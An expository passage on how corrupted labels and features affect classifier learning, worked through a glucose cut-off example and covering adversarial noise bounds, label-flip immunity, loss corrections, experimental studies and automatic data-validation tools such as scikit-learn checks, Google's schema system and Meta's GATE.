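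label corruption: (ℓ∘H, P∘λ) ≡ (λℓ∘H, P)

feature corruption: (ℓ∘H, P∘τ) ≡ (τ(ℓ∘H), P)

In the first line, λ acts on the loss alone, so learning from corrupted labels is equivalent to learning from clean labels with a different loss function. In the second line, τ acts on the loss and the candidates together, so the class of available classifiers changes too.

The two-label table shows what a changed loss can do. The ordinary loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. After the corruption, the learner behaves as if it had clean labels and these losses:

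| | Answer "condition" | Answer "no condition" |
|---|---|---|
| Person has the condition | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Person does not have it | 0.5 | 0.5 |

For people with the condition, a correct answer still lowers the expected error on the recorded labels, but for everyone else both answers have the same expected error. Every cut-off from 50.0 to 126.0 therefore has the same overall expected error, about 48 per cent, and the learner's selection among them will be more or less random. The rule "126 or more" is still in H, but its expected loss is no lower than that of "60 or more".

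If the label corruption depends on the features, the new loss does too. With the outdated sheet, the loss is the ordinary one for people with values below 120 or above 126. Between those values, the loss is reversed, so it penalizes correct answers. The available classifiers stay the same even in this case.

Noise in the features, by contrast, changes which rules the class contains. Applied to readings from the cheap meter, the rule "report the condition if the reading is at least 132.5" reports the condition with a probability of 26 per cent at a true glucose of 126, 50 per cent at 132.5 and 77 per cent at 140. Noise blurs every other candidate in the same way, so the class no longer contains any sharp cut-off on true glucose. This is why no cut-off brought the error on noisy readings below 5.9 per cent.

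When the feature corruption also depends on the label, a candidate can act in training like a rule that needs the label, which no real classifier has. With the ward meter, "131 or more" acts in training like a cut-off of 121 for people with the condition and 131 for everybody else. It makes no mistakes there, but only because the readings already reflect who has the condition.

This difference affects how corruption can be corrected. Existing methods correct for a known label corruption by adjusting the loss, but Iacovissi and colleagues conclude that these methods may not lead to accurate learning when features are corrupted. They also derive more general corrections, which they present as evidence of how hard the problem becomes rather than as a practical tool.

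The theory ranks corruptions by how much their kernels depend on, not by how much harm they do, and Iacovissi and colleagues warn against reading anything more into "complexity". A ward meter that reads 0.1 too high is a 2-dependent corruption but almost harmless, while the two-label table above is a simple corruption but leaves the learner unable to locate the cut-off. The results also concern the best achievable average loss and do not account for limited samples or imperfect optimisation. They require knowing what the kernel does to the data, and estimating that from corrupted data is in general an open question.

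### Readings in the wrong unit

Some laboratories report glucose in millimoles per litre (mmol/L). One mmol/L is about 18 mg/dL, so 126 mg/dL is 7.0 mmol/L. Suppose one clinic supplies 2,000 of the 10,000 rows in mmol/L and nobody converts them. The labels are correct, and the clinic's patients are no sicker than the other patients. Nearly all of the clinic's readings are between 2 and 10.

The learner still chooses among 1,000 cut-offs from 50.0 to 149.9. None of them classifies anyone at this clinic as having the condition, so the choice depends only on the other 8,000 rows, and the learner returns a cut-off at or very near 126. This cut-off misses all of the clinic's roughly 194 cases. They make up 20 per cent of all cases but only 1.9 per cent of all rows, so overall accuracy is 98.1 per cent. Accuracy would be about the same on a validation set drawn from the same table. It is high mainly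 because the condition is rare, and would drop to 90 per cent if half of the clinic's patients had the condition.

In the theory's terms, this is a simple feature corruption in which each true reading is unchanged with probability 0.8 and divided by 18 with probability 0.2. Each candidate then acts like a rule on clean readings that misses one in five of the people it would otherwise report. No candidate in H avoids this, but a richer class can contain a rule that does.

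One such class lets the learner use the clinic's name as a second feature and set a separate cut-off for each clinic. The learner will choose 7.0 for this clinic and 126 for the rest, and make no mistakes on the training set. Another class uses only the reading but allows ranges, and the rule "from 7.0 to 20, or at least 126" also fits perfectly, since almost nobody's glucose is as low as 20 mg/dL.

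Then the clinic notices its mistake and starts to report in mg/dL. All of its patients now have readings above 7.0, so the rule with separate cut-offs reports the condition for every one of them, wrongly in about 90 per cent of cases. Ignoring rounding, the accuracies are:

| Rule | Clinic reports in mmol/L | Clinic reports in mg/dL |
|---|---|---|
| One cut-off, 126 | 98.1% | 100% |
| A separate cut-off for each clinic | 100% | 81.9% |
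| Two ranges of readings | 100% | 100% |

The two flexible rules do equally well on the training set, so the caller cannot use training error to choose between them. The single cut-off does worst of the three on the training set, but it is correct for anyone whose reading is in the right unit. All of its errors come from one clinic, which is a clue to the mistake in the data. The flexible rules fit that mistake, so they leave no errors to investigate.

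### Accident and intent

The clinic did not choose its unit in order to produce a particular classifier. Statisticians have a standard model for data in which most rows are sound and the rest may be anything at all, known as Huber contamination after Peter Huber:

recorded distribution = (1 − η) × clean distribution + η × any other distribution

The wrong-unit table fits this model, with η equal to 0.2. The model does not usefully describe the cheap meter, because it accounts for how many rows are wrong but not for how wrong they are. Almost every reading from the meter is slightly wrong, so η would be close to 1.

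Leslie Valiant introduced a model of hostile data corruption in 1985. In the description given by Blanc (2026) in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, each row is a clean draw with probability 1 − η, and with probability η an adversary may choose any features and label. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, gave this adversary unlimited computing power and a view of everything the learner has done so far. *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (2022) describes Kearns and Li's model as a mixture of the clean distribution and an arbitrary adversarial one. The same formula can describe accidental corruption, except that the accident's cause then determines the corrupting distribution, rather than an adversary who picks the worst one.

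A small change to the glucose example shows how much damage this can do. Suppose the table gives bands instead of exact readings, and 6.2 per cent of people fall in the 120 to 126 band. A classifier has to give all of them the same answer. The true cut-off is either 120 or 126, and the learner can tell which only from the labels in this band.

An adversary who controls 5.8 per cent of the rows can make that impossible by filling them with wrongly labelled people from the band. The genuine rows from the band also make up 5.8 per cent of the table (6.2 per cent of the remaining 94.2), so half of the band's rows are labelled 1 and half are labelled 0, and the table looks the same whichever cut-off is true. Whatever answer the learner gives, it will be wrong for 6.2 per cent of people in one of the two cases.

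In general, the trick works on any group whose share of the population is η/(1 − η), because the false rows then exactly balance the genuine ones. A caller who wants to guarantee an error below e therefore needs η to be below

e / (1 + e)

A learner can reach an error of 5 per cent only if the adversary controls less than 4.8 per cent of the rows, and 1 per cent only if the adversary controls less than 0.99 per cent. Collecting more data does not help, because the adversary controls the same share of the larger sample. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* describes this limit as well known and independent of the sample size. According to the survey *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025), Valiant had already raised the possibility that learning works only when errors are very rare.

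If the class contains a perfect candidate, minimising training error nearly achieves this limit, with an error of about η/(1 − η), as Blanc reports from Kearns and Li's work. This bound also applies to accidental corruption, since an adversary could have produced the same rows, but it can be very pessimistic there. For the wrong-unit table, it allows an error of 25 per cent on correctly recorded patients, but the learner's rule made no errors on them.

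A classifier can do better by tossing a coin for each person in the band. It is then wrong for 3.1 per cent of people, whichever cut-off is true. Researchers had known since 1999 that no learner can get its error below half of η/(1 − η), but the methods that reached this figure needed enormous samples. Blanc's algorithm reaches it with a sample of reasonable size. This raises the tolerable rate to 2e/(1 + 2e), the form of the limit given in the 2025 survey. The coin is needed only because so many people share one band. With exact readings, a fixed cut-off of about 122.7 would divide them in half and do equally well.

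### Choosing which rows to corrupt

Deliberate tampering with training data is usually called poisoning. An attacker who can choose which rows to change is more dangerous than one who can change only a random share of them. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, 2025) compares these two adversaries and gives the best possible guarantees against both. It also matters whether the attacker can alter whole rows or only labels. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) shows that learning need not be harder when an adversary changes the labels than when label errors are random.

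The table below gives the lowest error a learner can guarantee when the attacker controls 5 per cent of the rows. The values apply to a very large sample and a class that contains a perfect candidate.

| Rows the attacker controls | What the attacker can change | Fixed answers | Random answers allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random 5% | Labels only | Close to 0% | Close to 0% |
| A random 5% | Whole rows | 5.3% | 2.6% |
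| A chosen 5% | Labels only | 10% | 5% |
| A chosen 5% | Whole rows | 10% | 7.5% |

The top row is low because the attacker can't concentrate the damage. If the attacker can change only a random 5 per cent of labels, about 95 per cent of the labels in any large band remain correct, and the majority still gives the right answer. An attacker who chooses the rows can use the whole 5 per cent on a group that makes up 10 per cent of the population. Half of the labels in that group are then wrong, and the learner has no way to identify which half.

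The 7.5 per cent in the bottom row falls to 5 if the learner knows how the features are distributed in the population. Blanc shows that a trustworthy sample of features without labels is enough. A hospital might therefore get some protection from readings it took itself, even if it could not afford to diagnose the patients.

All of these figures are for the worst case, in which the attacker knows the learner and the population well and the population contains a group of exactly the right size. A real attacker with the same number of rows may achieve much less. But the figures are also for a learner designed to get the best guarantee, and an ordinary library function may do worse. Diochnos gives a simple example in which a fairly modest amount of poisoning causes a learner that simply minimises training error to return a catastrophically bad classifier.

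## Which errors a learner can ignore

Random label changes do little harm even when an attacker makes them, and many accidental changes are also random. A tired clerk who occasionally ticks the wrong box, for example, does not single out one group of patients. Whether a learner can ignore the clerk's mistakes depends on how often each label is changed to the other and in which cases.

### When wrong labels leave the best rule unchanged

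Take all the cases with the same features, and let p be the share of them whose true label is 1. Suppose the clerk records a share a of the true 1s as 0, and a share b of the true 0s as 1. The recorded 1s are then the true 1s that survive, p × (1 − a), plus the true 0s that the clerk flips, (1 − p) × b. Together they come to

recorded share of 1s = (1 − a − b) × p + b

Cannings, Fan and Samworth (2018), in *Classification with imperfect training labels*, build their theory on this equation. The best rule for the recorded data answers 1 when the recorded share is at least one half. If a + b is below 1, that happens when

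p ≥ (0.5 − b) / (1 − a − b)

| True 1s recorded as 0 (a) | True 0s recorded as 1 (b) | Value of p at which the answer changes |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 50% |
| 40% | 40% | 50% |
| 30% | 0% | 71% |
| 0% | 30% | 29% |
| 30% | 50% | 0% |

When the two error rates are equal, the best answer still changes from 0 to 1 at 50 per cent, so the best rule for the recorded labels is also the best rule for the true ones. Researchers call this property immunity. If the clerk records 30 per cent of the true 1s as 0s and never records a true 0 as a 1, the best rule for the recorded labels gives the answer 0 for every case between 50 and 71 per cent, and that answer is wrong more often than not. The last row has the same error rates as the two-label table where the learner could not locate the glucose cut-off.

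With correct labels, the best cut-off on the cheap glucose meter was 132.5. If the laboratory fails to record 30 per cent of the people with the condition, the learned cut-off rises to about 138.8, the reading at which the chance of having the condition is 71 per cent. The total error rate rises only from 5.9 to 6.6 per cent, but the rule now misses 63 per cent of the people with the condition instead of 43 per cent.

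The same omissions would do no harm with the precise instrument. Everyone's true probability would then be either 0 or 1, and the corresponding recorded shares would be 0 and 70 per cent, both on the correct side of one half.

*Label Noise*, a 2024 conference paper by Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, extends both observations to any number of categories. If the features determine the true label, immunity holds exactly when the correct label remains the most common one in the records for every combination of features. If the categories can overlap without restriction, immunity is guaranteed only when the correct label remains the most common and the errors are spread evenly across all the others. With ten categories, almost 90 per cent of the labels can then be wrong.

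The rates may also differ from case to case. Cannings and colleagues let a and b depend on the features, and show that the best rule stays the same if a + b is always below 1 and the two rates do not differ too much. The closer p is to one half, the smaller the difference has to be. So a clerk who makes more mistakes on faintly printed forms does not change the best rule if faint print affects true 1s and true 0s equally and the clerk still labels most of the faint forms correctly.

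The laboratory's outdated sheet fails this test because b is 1 for everyone between 120 and 126. Only 6.2 per cent of the labels are wrong as a result, but they move the learned cut-off to 120. Flipping a random 40 per cent of the labels would leave the best cut-off at 126.

This immunity holds only when the decision threshold is 50 per cent. Suppose a clinic considers a missed case four times as bad as a false alarm, and so wants to flag anyone whose chance of having the condition is at least 20 per cent. If a and b are both 0.2, then even among people who certainly do not have the condition, 20 per cent are recorded as having it, and the clinic would flag everyone.

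Ranking people is safer, because a higher true probability always produces a higher recorded one as long as a and b are the same for all cases and add up to less than 1. Given enough data, a programme that admits the 3 per cent of patients with the highest probabilities would then choose the same patients whether it used the true labels or the recorded ones.

### What harmless noise costs

Immunity describes what happens with unlimited data. Angluin and Laird (1987), in *Learning from Noisy Examples*, studied how many examples a learner needs when each one starts with a correct label and a random process then flips it with probability r. In this model, a rule's error on the recorded labels depends on its true error in a simple way:

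recorded error = r + (1 − 2r) × true error

At r = 0.4, a perfect rule disagrees with 40 per cent of the recorded labels, and a rule with a true error of 10 per cent disagrees with 42 per cent. The noise has shrunk the difference between them from ten points to two. Sampling error falls with the square root of the number of rows, so detecting a difference one fifth as large takes 25 times as many rows. In general, the number of rows grows in proportion to

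1 / (1 − 2r)²

| Flip rate r | Rows needed, compared with no noise |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.6 times |
| 0.2 | 2.8 times |
| 0.3 | 6.3 times |
| 0.4 | 25 times |
| 0.45 | 100 times |

*Randomized Hypotheses and Minimum Disagreement Hypothesis for Learning with Noise* generalises a result by Laird to prove that this growth is enough, up to logarithmic factors, for a learner that minimises disagreements. It also proves that no method can do significantly better.

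For the glucose table, the agnostic guarantee was that the learned rule would be within 4.6 percentage points of the best. With 40 per cent of the labels flipped, the guarantee is still 4.6 points on the recorded labels, but this means 23 points on the true ones. A 23-point guarantee is worthless, because a rule that never reports the condition is wrong for only 9.7 per cent of people. Restoring the 4.6-point guarantee on the true labels would take 250,000 rows.

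The guarantee covers the worst case, and the actual learner would do far better. Near the cut-off, each 1 mg/dL interval of glucose contains about 86 of the 10,000 people. That is enough to show which label is in the majority, so the learned cut-off would usually fall within about 1 mg/dL of 126. The caller might still throw the rule away, because even a perfect classifier scores only 60 per cent on held-out rows with the same noise.

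Some learners need an adjustment to benefit from immunity. A k-nearest-neighbour classifier gives each new case the majority label among the k most similar training cases. If k is 1, it copies the label of the most similar case, even if that label was flipped. Cannings and colleagues prove that the classifier approaches the best possible rule under any equal flip rate r below one half, provided that k grows with the training set, but more slowly. Under their conditions, random flips multiply the part of its excess error that comes from chance variation by 1/(1 − 2r)², but do not change the part that comes from neighbours differing slightly from the new case.

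Cannings and colleagues also found that wrong labels can help. Suppose doctors are more likely to mislabel benign tumours that look malignant and malignant tumours that look benign. If, among tumours with a 55 per cent chance of being malignant, they mislabel 24 per cent of the benign ones but only 16 per cent of the malignant ones, the recorded share of malignant tumours is 57 per cent. The malignant majority is slightly larger in the recorded labels, so the learner needs fewer rows to find it. This requires the errors near the boundary to lean towards the more probable label, which is a strong assumption.

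### Learners that lose their immunity

The calculations so far assume a learner that counts disagreements and picks the rule with the fewest. Angluin and Laird showed that this search is intractable in general, although fast methods exist for particular classes of rules. Most library functions therefore minimise an easier loss function, often a convex one, whose bowl shape makes the lowest point easy to find. Hou, Qin and colleagues (2020) report in *A Non-Intrusive Correction Algorithm for Classification Problems with Corrupted Data* that counting disagreements is robust to equal flip rates in two-label problems, but most standard convex losses are not.

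Logistic regression, for example, fits a smooth S-shaped curve to the share of 1s and changes its answer where the curve crosses one half. On correct glucose labels it finds the cut-off of 126, because the curve can be as steep as necessary. If 20 per cent of the labels are flipped at random, the recorded share of 1s jumps from 20 to 80 per cent at 126, and no S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1 can match that. The best-fitting curve rises slowly and crosses one half at about 140. That cut-off misses three in four people with the condition, however many rows the caller collects. A learner that chose the cut-off disagreeing with the fewest labels would find 126 on the same rows.

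Cannings and colleagues analyse a similar failure in linear discriminant analysis, which estimates the frequency and average position of each class and draws a straight boundary between them. In their example, one class makes up 90 per cent of cases and the other 10 per cent. With correct labels, the method matches the best possible rule, which is wrong 7.0 per cent of the time. If a random 30 per cent of labels are wrong, the smaller class appears to make up 34 per cent of the data, and the estimated class averages move closer together. Their formula shows that the error then approaches 8.6 per cent as the training data grow, and the share of the smaller class that is misclassified rises from 54 to 84 per cent. Apart from rare coincidences, the method is unaffected only if the two classes are equally common.

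Boosting, which combines many weak rules into a stronger one, can fail more severely. Long and Servedio showed in 2010 that boosting methods based on a convex loss can fail when labels are randomly flipped, even on data they classify perfectly without noise.

A learner that minimises a convex loss can still tolerate label noise if it is flexible enough. Cannings and colleagues prove this for support vector machines, which earlier papers had described as doing badly with it. A version that can draw boundaries of almost any shape still approaches the best rule, at a rate at least as good as the one already proved for clean labels. The logistic curve failed because its loss was convex and the curve was too rigid to follow the recorded labels. A caller who wants to rely on immunity to label noise therefore needs to know which loss the library function minimises and what shapes of boundary it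 can draw.

### Repairing unequal flips when the rates are known

A clerk who records 30 per cent of true 1s as 0s, and never flips a 0, shifts the decision point from a 50 to a 71 per cent probability that the true label is 1. Anyone who knows both error rates can undo the shift by changing the loss so that, averaged over the clerk's errors, the new loss on the recorded label equals the ordinary loss on the true label.

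True 0s always keep their label here, so the charges for a recorded 0 stay as they were. A true 1 appears as a 1 seven times in ten and as a 0 three times in ten. For each answer, then,

0.7 × charge on a recorded 1 + 0.3 × charge on a recorded 0 = ordinary loss on a true 1

Solving for the unknown charge gives:

| | Answer "condition" | Answer "no condition" |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded as having the condition | −0.43 | 1.43 |
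| Recorded as not having it | 1 | 0 |

The negative charge is a reward that offsets the penalties a correct answer incurs when the clerk has missed a case. The average charge, 0.7 × (−0.43) + 0.3 × 1, comes to 0, the proper loss for a correct answer. With enough rows, a learner that minimises these charges finds the best rule for the true labels. Van Rooyen and Williamson generalise this method to any corruption that is fixed, known and reversible.

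Hou and colleagues leave the training alone and correct the model's output instead. If a trained model estimates a recorded probability q, rearranging the flip equation gives a true probability of

(q − b) / (1 − a − b)

With a = 0.3 and b = 0, a recorded probability of 0.35 corresponds to a true probability of 0.5, so the caller only has to lower the decision threshold from 0.5 to 0.35. For more than two categories, Hou and colleagues invert the table of flip probabilities. They prove that this recovers every true label if the training set is very large, the categories do not overlap and the model can reproduce the recorded probabilities. The table must also have an inverse. For two labels, it has none when a + b = 1, because the recorded label then carries no information about the true one.

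A correction based on the wrong rates can be worse than none. Suppose the caller assumes that the clerk missed 30 per cent of true 1s, but the clerk actually missed 10 per cent. Without a correction, the decision point would be 56 per cent, about 6 points above the correct 50. The corrected threshold of 0.35 puts it at 39 per cent, which is 11 points too low.

A caller who does not know the rates has little to gain from elaborate methods, according to Zhu and colleagues. They compare how far the recorded share and the true share are from one half:

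signal strength = (recorded share − 0.5) / (true share − 0.5)

A negative result counts as zero. Equal flip rates of 0.2 give a strength of 0.6 everywhere. Where most recorded labels are wrong, the strength is zero.

Suppose the recorded labels carry little or no signal about the true ones for a share ε of the population. Zhu and colleagues prove that, with two labels, no learner using only the recorded labels can guarantee an error less than ε/2 above the best possible. A learner that ignores the noise and picks the rule that disagrees least often with the recorded labels stays within ε of the best, plus an amount that shrinks as rows accumulate, provided its class contains the best rule for the recorded labels. Ignoring the noise is therefore nearly optimal in the worst case, but only because no other method can do much better without outside information.

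### Neural networks trained on mostly wrong labels

Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, tested how many wrong labels an ordinary neural network can tolerate. They kept a fixed set of correctly labelled images, added more and more randomly labelled ones, and measured accuracy on images with correct labels.

| Images | Random labels per correct label | Accuracy of the best network |
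|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 100 | 91% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten categories) | 10 | 85% |
| ImageNet (photographs in many categories) | 5 | 70%, counting any of five guesses |

In the digit experiment, only about 11 of every 101 labels were right, compared with 10.1 expected by chance. But the right label was still slightly more common than any single wrong one, which is what immunity requires. The type of network also mattered, since a perceptron, the simplest kind, reached only 40 per cent accuracy on the same digits.

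The number of rows needed grew about as much as the two-label theory predicts. With ten random labels for each correct one, reaching 90 per cent accuracy on the digits took 2,000 correct labels, or 22,000 rows in all. With fifty, it took 10,000 correct labels, or 510,000 rows. The correct label's lead over each wrong one fell from 1 in 11 to 1 in 51. If the required number of rows grows with the inverse square of that lead, it should have increased by a factor of 21.5, and it increased by a factor of 23.

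Random labels are the easy case, so Rolnick and colleagues also concentrated the errors on particular wrong digits. They used twenty noisy labels per correct one and gradually made one wrong digit more common. Accuracy hardly changed until that digit was about as common as the correct one, at which point accuracy dropped from around 90 per cent to around 50.

This drop later led to an argument in an online forum about whether AI systems trained on human ratings learn the raters' systematic mistakes. One side thought the experiment confirmed that they do, since a network trained on labels that are usually wrong in the same way should learn the wrong label. The other side replied that mislabelling ones as sevens 40 per cent of the time is also a systematic mistake, and that the network had not learned it.

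The flip equation explains most of this. A network trained on such labels should estimate a 40 per cent chance of a seven, but its top answer is still a one, and Rolnick and colleagues scored only the top answer. One participant objected that accuracy in some of the experiments fell well before any wrong label became as common as the correct one, which this account does not predict. A shortage of correct labels is a likely reason, since accuracy recovered when Rolnick and colleagues supplied more of them. However, they stopped at the point where a wrong label was as common as the correct one, so they never tested labels that are usually wrong, like those the outdated sheet produced between 120 and 126 mg/dL.

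Zhu and colleagues studied real human mistakes, using versions of CIFAR-10 that people had relabelled. In the noisiest version, 40 per cent of the labels are wrong. A large network trained directly on noisy labels fitted the mistakes as well, and its accuracy fell as the noise increased. They then took image features from DINOv2, a model trained without labels, and trained only a linear classifier on the noisy labels. On the noisiest version, this classifier reached 95.7 per cent accuracy, slightly below the 96.3 per cent of one specialised method on the public leaderboard. On the less noisy versions, it reached about 98.7 per cent and beat the specialised methods. The comparison somewhat favours the linear classifier, because its accuracy depends heavily on the quality of the DINOv2 features.

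Zhu and colleagues also estimated that the wrong label was more likely than the right one for at most about 4 per cent of images. If that is right, people made many mistakes but rarely agreed on the same one. They present the estimate as a conjecture, and it relies on two fitted models.

### Classifiers trained on damaged DNA sequences

Karr and Ruane (2026), in *Effects of Training Data Quality on Classifier Performance*, damaged the features as well as the labels. The task was to decide whether a short piece of DNA came from an adenovirus, the virus that causes COVID-19 or the original SARS virus. The training set had 5,869 simulated pieces, each 101 letters long, and the features were the frequencies of the 64 possible three-letter combinations. They trained four classifiers (a Bayes classifier, a small neural network, a decision tree and a random forest) and tested them on 6,000 undamaged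 pieces. With undamaged training data, the classifiers' accuracy ranged from about 74 to 86 per cent.

Karr and Ruane then randomly replaced letters in the training set with different ones, using the same probability for each letter. As this probability rose to about 0.75, accuracy fell steadily and at nearly the same rate for all four classifiers. Accuracy then collapsed, and almost every answer was "adenovirus".

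The paper does not explain the figure of 0.75 and suggests that it may be specific to the setting studied. A simple candidate explanation is that DNA has four letters. If each replacement is equally likely to be any of the other three, then at a probability of 0.75 every position is equally likely to hold each letter, whatever was there before, so the training data contain no information about the virus. The ten-category limit of 90 per cent wrong labels comes from the same arithmetic, with ten options instead of four. The four-letter explanation would also account for why the collapse stayed at 0.75 when the initial training data were already damaged, but not for why the classifiers chose the adenovirus.

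The four classifiers mostly agreed below the collapse because they were mostly right, and they agreed again above it because they were all wrong in the same way. Above the collapse, a caller who trained several classifiers on the same table and took their agreement as a sign that they were right would have been misled.

When Karr and Ruane damaged the training pieces from only two of the three viruses, the classifiers increasingly assigned everything to the spared virus. This happened whichever virus they spared and with all three classifiers they tried. Real pieces of DNA look more like clean training data than like noise, so a laboratory that kept better records for one virus would bias the classifier toward that virus.

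The random forest's answers began to shift when about 75 per cent of the labels were wrong, the neural network behaved erratically from much lower levels, and the decision tree's answers hardly changed. These results for wrong labels are harder to interpret because they only count how often each classifier named each virus. A classifier can name the three viruses in the right proportions and still be wrong about most of the individual pieces.

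The neural network also had only one hidden unit per layer, so we can learn little about modern networks from its behaviour. Karr and Ruane warn against generalising from a single scientific problem.

### Who can know that the errors are harmless

Whether a learner can safely ignore label errors depends on the labelling process, the learner itself and how the classifier is used. No single party has direct knowledge of all three.

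| What has to be true | Who is in a position to know |
|---|---|
| For every kind of case, the correct label is more common in the records than any wrong one | The data producer, or someone who relabels a sample |
| If the classes overlap, mistakes are equally likely in each direction | The data producer, or someone who relabels a sample |
| The learner keeps its immunity under this kind of noise | The library maker, or a caller who knows the method |
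| There are enough rows for the flip rate | The caller, if somebody supplies the rate |
| The classifier answers at 50 per cent, with no other threshold | The deployer |
| Features contain the same errors in training and in use | The data producer and the deployer together |

The training set cannot show whether the labels meet the conditions, just as it could not distinguish the two clinics with different cut-offs. If 35 per cent of a group of similar patients have the label 1, the labels may be correct, or 50 per cent may have the condition and the clerk missed three in ten of them. Some methods estimate flip rates from the data alone, but only under further assumptions.

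The data producer does not always know either. The laboratory with the outdated sheet would probably say, if asked, that none of its labels were wrong. Even an accurate count of the wrong labels would not show which patients they affect. To find that out, somebody has to compare a sample of the labels with the current definition of the condition.

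## What checks on the data can and cannot find

Comparing labels with the current definition of a condition takes an expert's time, so most training data only go through automatic checks. Some of these checks need only the table itself, while others compare it with earlier tables or a trained model.

### What a library tests when training starts

scikit-learn is a free and widely used library of learners for the Python programming language. A caller trains one of them by passing it the features and the labels as two separate arguments. The documentation of scikit-learn's *check_X_y*, the library's standard input check, sets out what these must look like. The features must form a two-dimensional table with at least one row and one column, and the labels must form a single column of the same length. By default, neither may contain infinite values or NaN ("not a number", a common marker for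 a gap). If the features contain text, the function tries to convert it to numbers and stops with an error if it can't.

Scikit-learn's classifiers also check the type of label. In a copy of the library's source code on GitVerse, they stop with the message "Unknown label type" if the labels are continuous numbers such as 0.1 and 0.6. According to scikit-learn's developer guidance, they accept both text and whole numbers, and each distinct value becomes a category.

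| What the caller passes | Result |
|---|---|
| 10,000 readings and 9,999 labels | Rejected |
| A flat list of readings instead of a table | Rejected |
| A table with no rows | Rejected |
| A gap marked NaN among the readings | Rejected by default, though some learners accept it |
| A gap marked NaN among the labels | Rejected |
| The word "high" among the readings | Rejected |
| Labels such as 0.37 | Rejected |
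| A gap marked −99 among the readings | Accepted |
| A reading in the wrong unit | Accepted |
| A wrong label | Accepted |
| Labels spelled "yes" in some rows and "Yes" in others | Accepted as two categories |
| Labels that have slipped down by one row | Accepted, if the lengths still match |

The last of these mistakes would ruin the glucose classifier. If every label belongs to the previous patient, it has no connection with the reading beside it. The learner would then match the most recorded labels by flagging almost nobody, so it would choose a cut-off near 149.9, the highest available. That cut-off would agree with about 90 per cent of the recorded labels but miss more than nine in ten people with the condition.

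The rules in the table come mostly from the documentation for scikit-learn 1.6. According to scikit-learn's *Version 1.9* (2026), the newest release came out in June, but the index of *sklearn.utils* still lists the same input checks.

An optional scikit-learn setting, described in *sklearn.utils.check_array*, would catch the −99 by rejecting negative values. It is off by default, presumably because negative numbers are normal in many datasets, and it would not catch a missing value marked as 0 or 999. The library also records the number and names of the columns during training and can compare later data with them, according to *validate_data*. This comparison can find a missing column, but not a column whose unit changes while its name stays the same.

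scikit-learn's *Imputation of missing values* states the wider assumption, which is that all values are numerical and that all "have and hold meaning". Software can test whether a value is numerical, but whether it has the intended meaning depends on how somebody obtained it.

The same page describes tools that fill gaps, for instance with the column's average. If a caller uses one on the glucose table, it replaces each missing reading with a value of about 100, and the table then passes the check. The tool can add a column marking the values it filled in, but only if the caller asks for it. Without that column, nothing in the table distinguishes the filled-in values from real readings.

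### Schemas and comparisons between batches

A check can find more if somebody first describes what the data should contain. In *Data Validation for Machine Learning* (2019), Eric Breck and colleagues present a system that Google built around such a description, called a schema. The software computes summary statistics for an initial batch of data and drafts a schema from them. For each feature, the draft gives the type of value, whether every row must have one, how many values a row may hold and which values are allowed. An engineer corrects the draft and stores it with the code.

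The system then compares every new batch with the schema. If a batch contains an unknown country code, for example, the engineer receives an alert and a suggested change to the schema that would permit the code. The engineer has to decide whether the data or the schema is wrong.

The system also compares batches with each other, and training data with the data that the finished model receives. For features with a fixed set of values, it uses the largest change in the share of any one value:

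distance = max over all values v of | share of v in batch 1 − share of v in batch 2 |

Breck and colleagues prefer a limit on the distance between batches to a significance test because, with enough rows, even differences too small to matter are statistically significant. Suppose two batches contain a million patients each, and the share with the condition rises from 9.7 to 9.8 per cent. The rise is significant at the 5 per cent level, but the distance is only 0.1 percentage points, far below any limit an engineer would be likely to set.

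Another part of the system tests the training program by generating artificial rows that satisfy the schema and running the program on them. If the program takes the logarithm of a feature and the schema allows zeros, the run fails. The team then discovers that the program requires the feature to be positive, a condition nobody had written into the schema.

Hundreds of product teams at Google used the system, on several petabytes of data a day. The Google Play app store team found that a few features were always present in its training data but always missing from the logs of the model in use. When the team removed this difference in an online experiment, installations from the store's main page rose by 2 per cent. Checking either table alone would not have found this fault, because each was normal for its source. This is Google's account of its own system, but the experiment is good evidence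 that the fault mattered.

Comparisons of this kind detect changes, and a change is not always an error. Suppose the glucose laboratory switches from the correct sheet to the outdated one in June. The share of people labelled as having the condition rises from 9.7 to 15.9 per cent, which would trigger an alert if the limit were 5 percentage points. If the laboratory has always used the outdated sheet, the share is 15.9 per cent every month and there is no alert. If it then switches to the correct sheet, the drop in the share triggers an alert even though the labels are now correct.

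A schema drafted from faulty data has the same weakness. If the first batch already mixes two units, the draft will allow readings as low as 2, and later batches in the wrong unit will pass. The engineer who reviews the draft can correct this only if they know what glucose readings should look like.

### False alarms

Schema checks miss many faults even when engineers maintain the schemas. *Automatic and Precise Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) describes pipelines at Meta that used schema checks but still had many data problems. These pipelines retrain their models several times a week on tens of thousands of features, so many that bugs elsewhere in the company almost always corrupt some of them.

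Testing each feature separately produces too many alarms. With 20,000 independent features and a 5 per cent significance level, about 1,000 would trigger an alarm every day by chance. Real features are often closely related, so a single bug can set off hundreds of alarms at once. Shankar and colleagues give the example of separate features for whether somebody watched a video for one, two and five seconds. Normal differences between weekdays and weekends also cause alarms. Engineers at the company had abandoned an earlier tool because they had to adjust its thresholds by hand.

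An unnecessary alarm has a cost as well, because it stops the company from replacing a model that is going out of date. Shankar and colleagues therefore developed a method called GATE, which tries to raise an alarm only when a day's data will harm the model. It works as follows:

1. For each feature, GATE summarises the day's data in six numbers: the share of values present, the mean, the standard deviation, the number of distinct values, the share taken by the most common value, and the distance between that day's distribution and the previous day's.
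2. It expresses each number as a deviation from its average over the previous seven days, measured in standard deviations.
3. It groups features that tend to move together and averages the size of the deviations within each group, so that a hundred related features do not count as a hundred separate problems.
4. It compares the result with the most similar earlier days that had no known failure, and raises an alarm if even these are very different.

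Comparing Monday with individual earlier days, rather than with Sunday or a weekly average, prevents most of the weekend alarms.

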